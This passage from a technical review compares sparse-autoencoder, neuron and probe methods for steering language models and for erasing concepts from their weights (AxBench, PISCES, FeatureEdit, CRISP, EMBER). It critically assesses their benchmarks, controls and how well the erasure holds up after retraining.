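Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on 500 concepts at each of four sites in the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and 9B chat models. They took the concepts from the automated labels of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, they steered the model while it followed ordinary instructions, and a language model rated the responses from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

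$$\frac{3}{1/a+1/b+1/c},$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. A response full of baseball that ignores the instruction therefore scores nothing.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
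| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

SAE latents did badly even though the concepts came from their own labels. The labels may have pointed to the wrong latents, so the researchers used labelled examples to find the latent that best detected each concept. The average detection AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Linear probes also detected concepts well but steered poorly, with an AUC of 0.940 and a steering score of 0.098.

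Every other method in the table except prompting learned from 144 labelled examples per concept, which an SAE doesn't need. Wu and colleagues also point out that the automated labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts, which partly explains the low scores.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better results from SAEs on the same benchmark. They used Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents at layers 17 and 32 of the residual stream. These are the main things they changed:

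- **Labels.** They replaced the automated labels with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent received the tag, such as "baseball", whose posts best matched its activity.
- **Selection.** They dropped rare tags and latents with a low output score, then kept only the 50 best matches for each site.
- **Edit.** They set the latent to a fixed value on every token, where Wu and colleagues had added a multiple of its direction.
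- **Dictionary.** Their SAEs were sparser, with about 10 active latents per token.

With these changes, latents from several Stack Exchange sites steered about as well as the LoRA reference, but overall still less well than prompting. When the researchers tested 100 random latents with their automated labels, the scores were low, much as in the original benchmark.

Sparsity made little difference in Jørgensen and Hansen's tests, and dropping the output score made a modest difference. The selected latents steered better than random ones even with their old automated labels, so the choice of latents accounts for part of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each latent, which they describe as a departure from AxBench. But Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept too, so the separate tuning probably accounts for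 little of the improvement.

The LoRA comparison is weaker than it sounds because LoRA's score comes from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is simpler than an automated label, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason. Ratings of whether the concept was present give better support, since latents scored close to prompting on them when both used the new tags.

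The two studies mostly address different questions. Wu and colleagues sampled latents and found that an arbitrary one usually does poorly at what its label describes. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for latents that match a tag unusually well and found that many of these control the topic. A large dictionary can contain hundreds of effective latents and still score poorly on average. For someone with a particular concept in mind, Jørgensen and Hansen's result is encouraging only if the dictionary has a good match for that concept.

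It is harder to explain why selecting latents for detection helped Jørgensen and Hansen but not Wu and colleagues. The reason may be that they used different kinds of concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen used tags that apply to whole posts, and their method counts how much of a post activates a latent, which favours latents for broad topics. Many of the automated labels used by Wu and colleagues describe single tokens, and a latent that recognises a token is more likely to be an input feature, like the one for "primary".

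MLP neurons offer another way to steer without training a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in open models by their most activating passages, automated descriptions and the tokens their MLP vectors promote. They used those MLP vectors as steering vectors and found that they worked about as well as trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, the same kind of neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Linear probes show the reverse pattern. This difference makes sense because the model itself writes MLP vectors to the residual stream. Shafran and colleagues' groups of neurons, which steered better than SAE latents, have the same advantage.

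Adding a neuron's MLP vector on every token differs from editing the neuron, because the neuron normally writes that vector only in certain contexts and other neurons may promote the same concept. Ablating the neuron may therefore leave the concept in place even when adding its vector steers the model well.

### Whether the edit uses the model's own computation

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) separates two claims that steering studies often conflate. If adding a vector reliably makes a model refuse, the vector can be used to control refusal, but this doesn't show that the model has an internal refusal variable along that direction. The stronger claim needs evidence that the effect transfers to other kinds of text, is confined to a small part of the activation space, and combines properly with the rest of the model's computation.

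Farrell and colleagues tested this by keeping the original latents as detectors but pushing the model along the directions of randomly chosen latents. In Gemma 2 2B, unlearning got much worse, so the biology latents' directions mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked about as well. The latents in that model seem to have only detected biology questions, and almost any large push spoiled the answer. Measuring only accuracy on the test questions would have missed this difference between the models.

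Steering often uses large edits, and the model may respond to them in ways that its behaviour on ordinary text doesn't predict. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that, in the settings it studied, almost all of the average steering edit typically lay outside the span of the observed activations. This may overstate how unnatural the edits are, because a finite sample of text can't span every direction the model uses. It does mean that activations from that sample contain little information about what such an edit will do.

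In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produces four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model toward their own task, but their sum steered it toward a third, unrelated one. Neither result should be possible if a vector's direction always stood for a concept and its length for the concept's intensity.

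Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so SAE latents might be better behaved. He sees no reason to consider SAE directions more natural, though he allows that some directions may really be linear. The experiments prove that such vectors exist, but not that they are common among latents. They are still a good reason to test an edit at the exact strength that will be used, since a latent's label describes activations in the normal range and the edit may be far outside it.

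Multi-step questions test whether a model uses an edited fact in further reasoning, as it should if the edit really changed what the model takes the fact to be. *AlignSAE* (2025) used labels to train latents that each match a chosen concept, then swapped latents to change the model's answers. The swaps succeeded 94.8% of the time on questions that need one fact, but at most 7.86% of the time on questions that need two facts in sequence. With an ordinary SAE, the success rate on the two-fact questions was about 1.5–2.7%. According to the paper, the success rate drops because the edit changes only one token position in one layer, while the attention layers that carry out the second step also read from all the earlier positions, which still hold the original information.

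## Erasing knowledge from MLP weights by feature

An edit to activations must be applied every time the model runs, so anyone with the weights can leave it out. To remove knowledge permanently, researchers have to change the weights. PISCES, a method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, finds the MLP vectors that carry a concept and rewrites them. The edited model then runs without the dictionary.

### How PISCES rewrites an MLP vector

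PISCES uses an SAE trained on an MLP layer's outputs as its disentangler, the tool that rewrites a vector as a combination of separate directions. The researchers justify applying it to MLP vectors by pointing out that every output is a weighted sum of them. If latent $j$ has encoder weights $e_j$ and direction $\hat d_j$, the procedure is:

1. Pick two to five tokens that stand for the concept, such as *Greek*, *Greece* and *Athens* for Greek culture, and add variants and similar tokens. Project each latent's direction onto the vocabulary and keep the latents that have more than four of these tokens at the top or bottom of their lists. By hand, discard latents that mix in other concepts, such as one that lists *Italians*, *Americans* and *Egyptians* alongside *Greece*. Also discard any latent whose removal clearly damages general knowledge.
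2. Measure how strongly each MLP vector $v_i$ contains each chosen latent, and record the highest value in the layer:

$$m_{ij}=e_j\cdot v_i,\qquad M_j=\max_i m_{ij}.$$

3. Select every vector with $m_{ij}\ge\tau M_j$ for some chosen latent. The researchers tried values of $\tau$ from 0.2 to 0.95.
4. In each selected vector, replace $m_{ij}$ with $-\mu M_j$ for the latents that passed the threshold, with $\mu$ between 4 and 50.
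5. Rebuild the vector from all its latents, $\bar v_i=\sum_k \bar m_{ik}\,\hat d_k$, where $\bar m_{ik}$ are the values after step 4, and put it in the place of $v_i$.

Step 1 chooses latents by the tokens they promote, which suits an edit meant to change the output, but the researchers note that vocabulary projection is less reliable in early layers. Every rebuilt vector introduces some error, so the threshold in step 3 keeps the number of rebuilt vectors small.

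Step 4 reverses the concept's contribution instead of just deleting it. Suppose a latent's highest value is 2, one vector has a value of 1.6, and $\mu=10$. Deleting the latent's contribution would lower 1.6 to 0, but PISCES lowers it to −20, so a neuron that slightly promoted the concept now strongly suppresses it.

The sign of the edit matters because a gated neuron can have a negative activation, which reverses what its MLP vector promotes. The researchers therefore run text about the concept through the model and check which sign each neuron's activation usually has. If it is usually negative, they flip the sign of the edit, and they flip it again if the concept's tokens are at the bottom of the latent's list. If a neuron takes both signs on such text, the edit would still promote the concept when the activation has the less common sign.

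### Is a single MLP vector a fair input for the SAE?

The argument from weighted sums is partly right. Ignoring biases and the activation threshold, a latent's encoder output for the whole layer is

$$e_j\cdot\sum_i a_iv_i=\sum_i a_i\,(e_j\cdot v_i),$$

so $m_{ij}$ is exactly what neuron $i$ contributes to latent $j$ per unit of activation. That makes it a sensible way to find relevant neurons.

Rebuilding a vector is harder to justify. The SAE learned to reconstruct typical outputs, which combine many neurons, and a single MLP vector may look nothing like them. Suppose two neurons have the MLP vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and are always equally active. The SAE is trained only on multiples of (1, 1), so one latent along (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct them perfectly. Given (1, 0) alone, the same latent returns (0.5, 0.5). If researchers rebuild the first vector and leave the second as it was, the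 layer's output changes from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1.5) before they have removed anything.

The paper also defines steps 2 and 5 as plain multiplication by the encoder and decoder weights. This leaves out the threshold that normally keeps most latents inactive, so thousands of them could make small contributions to a rebuilt vector. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report how accurately their SAEs rebuild individual MLP vectors, so the main evidence that the rebuilding works well enough is how the edited models behave.

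### Eleven concepts and four rival methods

The researchers erased eleven concepts, among them Harry Potter, golf, guns, uranium and the Republic of Ireland, from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared PISCES with four other methods that change the weights. RMU, the fine-tuning method described earlier, disrupts activations on the unwanted topic. ELM trains a small set of added weights to change what the model predicts about the topic. MEMIT and AlphaEdit rewrite individual facts. For each method, concept and model, the researchers tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one that best balanced erasure, preserved knowledge and coherent text on separate validation data.

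They tested each edited model on 50 open questions about the erased concept, on questions about similar topics (such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter), and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They also fine-tuned the edited models on text about the concept, with sentences that might answer the test questions removed, and asked the questions again. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's, with Gemma first and Llama second.

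| Method | Erased concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Erased concept after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PISCES | 14.3 / 7.7 | 84.1 / 87.6 | 97.2 / 99.4 | 51.5 / 65.4 |
| RMU | 21.8 / 8.3 | 77.2 / 86.7 | 92.3 / 99.3 | 79.4 / 93.2 |
| ELM | 15.0 / 21.2 | 53.9 / 71.1 | 89.3 / 98.2 | 85.4 / 103.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.1 / 24.5 | 38.0 / 58.7 | 56.9 / 92.8 | 52.1 / 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 / 73.6 | 40.1 / 77.2 | 57.0 / 80.7 | 79.5 / 102.3 |

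PISCES has the best average in every column, but some of the differences are tiny. In Llama, its lead over RMU before retraining is less than one percentage point on each measure, well within the error bars. In Gemma, ELM erased the concepts about as well as PISCES but did much more damage to similar topics.

The edited models usually stayed fluent. A Gemma model with Harry Potter knowledge erased said Draco Malfoy's father was called Lionel instead of Lucius. Another with golf erased answered a question about where the ball must be sunk by describing the pocket of a pool table. The models gave these wrong answers confidently, with no sign that anything was missing, and often drew them from a neighbouring topic.

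PISCES has its clearest advantage after retraining (last column), when its models recovered much less of the erased knowledge than RMU or ELM models. MEMIT matched PISCES in Gemma, but it had also cut that model's MMLU performance by over 40%, so the low recovery there is weak evidence of precise erasure.

Even so, retraining restored about 43% of the accuracy that PISCES had removed in Gemma and 63% in Llama. The researchers checked 5% of the retraining paragraphs by hand and found no answers to the test questions. Unless the models could work out the answers from related text, much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

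It is also unclear why PISCES models recover less. The edit may remove more of the knowledge, or fine-tuning may take longer to undo its large negative values. Repeating the retraining test on models where the chosen latents were set to zero instead would help separate these explanations.

### When the dictionary lacks the right latents

PISCES can only erase what the dictionary has a latent for. To see how much this matters, Gur-Arieh and colleagues rated the latents they had selected in Gemma. A latent scored 1 for alignment if its tokens represented the target concept, and 0 if they represented something else, such as sports in general when the target was baseball. After the edit, Gemma's accuracy tended to be lower on concepts with better-aligned latents, with a correlation of −0.72.

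Uranium is the clearest failure. None of its seven latents scored 1, and the paper's examples are about nuclear topics in general, with tokens such as *nuclear*, *radioactive* and *isotope*. Accuracy on uranium fell only to 36.8% of the original. Pornography also had no aligned latents, and its accuracy fell only to 40%.

These two concepts produce the whole correlation. Across the other nine, the paper's per-concept figures give a weak correlation in the opposite direction, about +0.26, though alignment varies little because it is perfect for seven of the nine. The data support the simpler claim that erasure was worst for the two concepts with no matching latents.

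The second pattern is no more reliable than the first, because it depends mostly on one concept, guns. Concepts with more selected latents tended to have lower MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.64, and the researchers suggest that reconstruction errors accumulate. Guns had 17 latents and an MMLU score of 84.9%, and without it the correlation is about −0.17.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not measure whether splitting explains the 17 gun latents, or whether a dictionary that is too small explains the missing uranium latent. They selected latents from all of the model's layers, so the 17 gun latents could average less than one per layer, with no splitting at all. A uranium latent might also exist but promote tokens that the search didn't look for. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer would be a better test of both explanations.

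Absorption could cause a fault that would not show up in the ratings. In the earlier derivation, the general latent's encoder weights were $d_1-d_2$. If a neuron's MLP vector were $d_1+d_2$, this latent's value for it would be $1-1=0$, and PISCES would not edit the neuron even though it writes the general concept. People inspect the latent's own direction, which would look perfect. Nobody has checked whether this happens in the edited models.

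Good latents also don't guarantee that the erasure will last. All nine latents for golf got top marks for alignment and clarity, and accuracy on golf fell to 3.8%. Retraining brought it back to 76.9%, but raised accuracy on uranium only from 36.8% to 42.1%. Evidently, erasing with well-matched latents can block a concept's usual route to the output while leaving enough behind for fine-tuning to restore it.

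### FeatureEdit and the comparison with neurons

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, also use an SAE to edit MLP weights, with a method they call FeatureEdit. They first compared SAE latents with neurons in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, on facts such as a region's official language or a journalist's employer. For each fact, they ablated either the most active latents or the neurons with the highest estimated contribution, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell.

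Ablating latents from the residual stream after the MLP layer lowered that probability by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times as much as ablating neurons. Ablating a single latent lowered it by about 60%, three times as much as ablating a single neuron. The latents were also easier to explain than the neurons. When GPT-4o-mini predicted the latents' activations from their explanations, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real activations, around four times the correlation for neurons.

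The ablation results don't compare neurons and latents fairly, however. To ablate a neuron, the researchers set its activation to zero and left everything else alone. To ablate a latent, they encoded the activation vector, set the latent to zero, and replaced the original vector with the reconstruction. This removed both the latent and everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct. They didn't add the reconstruction error back, and they report no control that inserted the reconstruction without ablating anything.

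Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.8, the reconstruction alone lowers it to 0.5, and ablating the latent lowers it further to 0.2. The reported drop would be 75%, but half of it would come from reconstruction error. The true share is unknown but could be substantial. In the GPT-2 experiment on cities and countries, inserting an SAE reconstruction at one layer alone removed 12–23% of the model's knowledge of the cities.

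The paper's description of its SAEs adds to this concern. Chen and colleagues say the SAEs come from Gemma Scope and define them with separate encoder and decoder weights, but their ablation formula decodes with the transpose of the encoder. If they decoded this way in practice, the reconstructions could be much worse than usual. They also ran the same procedure with directions from other methods, such as PCA, and SAE latents had the largest effect. But each method has its own reconstruction error, so this comparison doesn't resolve the concern.

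Shone and Dunlap found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, so the effect of a single neuron is also a poor guide to how useful neurons are as a group.

FeatureEdit is simpler than PISCES. It decodes one latent at a time to find which entries of the activation vector it involves, marks the entries above 0.1 in absolute value, and sets the corresponding weights in the MLP layer's output matrix to zero. Chen and colleagues describe this as finer than deleting whole neurons, but their final formula sets entire columns of the matrix to zero, and each column is one neuron's MLP vector. Either way, setting a weight to zero removes it for every other concept that depends on it, whereas PISCES tries to keep the rest of each vector.

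To test the method on private information, the researchers invented 1,500 phone numbers, home addresses and email addresses, each with six phrasings of the question. They fine-tuned the models on this data and then tried to erase it. These are approximate results:

| Measure | FeatureEdit | Deleting neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fails to give the private fact | 80% | 65% |
| Still fails when the question is rephrased | 70% | 25% |
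| Still answers unrelated questions correctly | 70% | 20% |
| Change in perplexity (how badly the model predicts text) | 10% | 30% |

FeatureEdit did much better on rephrased questions, where deleting neurons mostly failed to hide the private facts. These results come from running the edited weights without the SAE, so the missing control for reconstruction error doesn't affect them. But deleting neurons is a weak baseline, since it broke about 80% of the answers to unrelated questions. FeatureEdit also broke about 30% of them, which is a lot of damage for removing some phone numbers. Chen and colleagues did not compare FeatureEdit with RMU or similar methods, or retrain the edited models to see whether the facts would return. Facts that a model has just learned from a small fine-tuning set may also be easier to remove than knowledge it learned from many documents during pretraining.

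### Later methods and the knowledge that survives

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Newer feature-based methods have had the same problem.

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) selects latents automatically instead of by hand. It finds residual-stream latents that are more active on the unwanted text than on harmless text from the same field. It then fine-tunes a small set of added weights to keep those latents' activations low on the unwanted text, while keeping activations on the harmless text close to the originals. This lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 68% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on ordinary biology fell only from 77% to 74%, compared with 68% after RMU.

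A model can satisfy this training objective without losing the knowledge, because the information may survive in other latents or in the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, a 2026 paper by Suslik, Shafran and Geva, tested on 18 concepts how well such erasure lasts. Its main tests were multiple-choice, where a model only has to recognise the right answer. It leaves PISCES out of the main comparison because PISCES suppresses what a model writes but does poorly at multiple-choice erasure. The original open-ended questions could not have revealed this serious limitation.

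Suslik and colleagues suspected that some of the knowledge that survives MLP edits is in the token embeddings, which those edits don't change. Their method, EMBER, factorises the embeddings of tokens from text about the concept and from neutral text, then subtracts the components that belong to the concept. After they erased Harry Potter from Gemma with EMBER and an MLP edit, the model could still describe Prince Harry, although EMBER had changed the embedding of the token *Harry*.

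They combined EMBER with RMU, with CRISP, and with their own MLP method, which is based on semi-NMF and edits both the neurons' input weights and their MLP vectors. They found that editing only the input weights tended to erase more than editing only the MLP vectors, as PISCES does. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 84% on the target concepts and 92% on similar topics.

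| Method | Erased concept | Erased concept after retraining | Similar topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 23% | 70% | 78% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22% | 47% | 82% |
| CRISP | 37% | 76% | 77% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 27% | 52% | 79% |
| Semi-NMF with EMBER | 29% | 35% | 76% |

The semi-NMF version regained only six points, so its erasure was by far the most persistent. Editing the embeddings also made the other two methods much harder to reverse, which supports the idea that MLP layers store only part of a model's information about a concept. But all five versions damaged neighbouring knowledge more than the table shows. When the models wrote their own answers, accuracy on similar topics fell from 79% to between 43% and 56%. EMBER also edits only English tokens, so the concept may remain available in other languages.

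Researchers working on image generators have tried other ways to work around a poor dictionary. *SAEmnesia* (2025) uses labels to train one latent for each concept, which avoids searching for the group of latents that a concept is split across. With an ordinary SAE, that search covers up to 30 group sizes and seven edit strengths, or up to 210 combinations per concept, while a single latent needs only the seven strengths. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses latents only to find the parts of an image that contain the concept, then replaces the activations there with ones from elsewhere in the same image.
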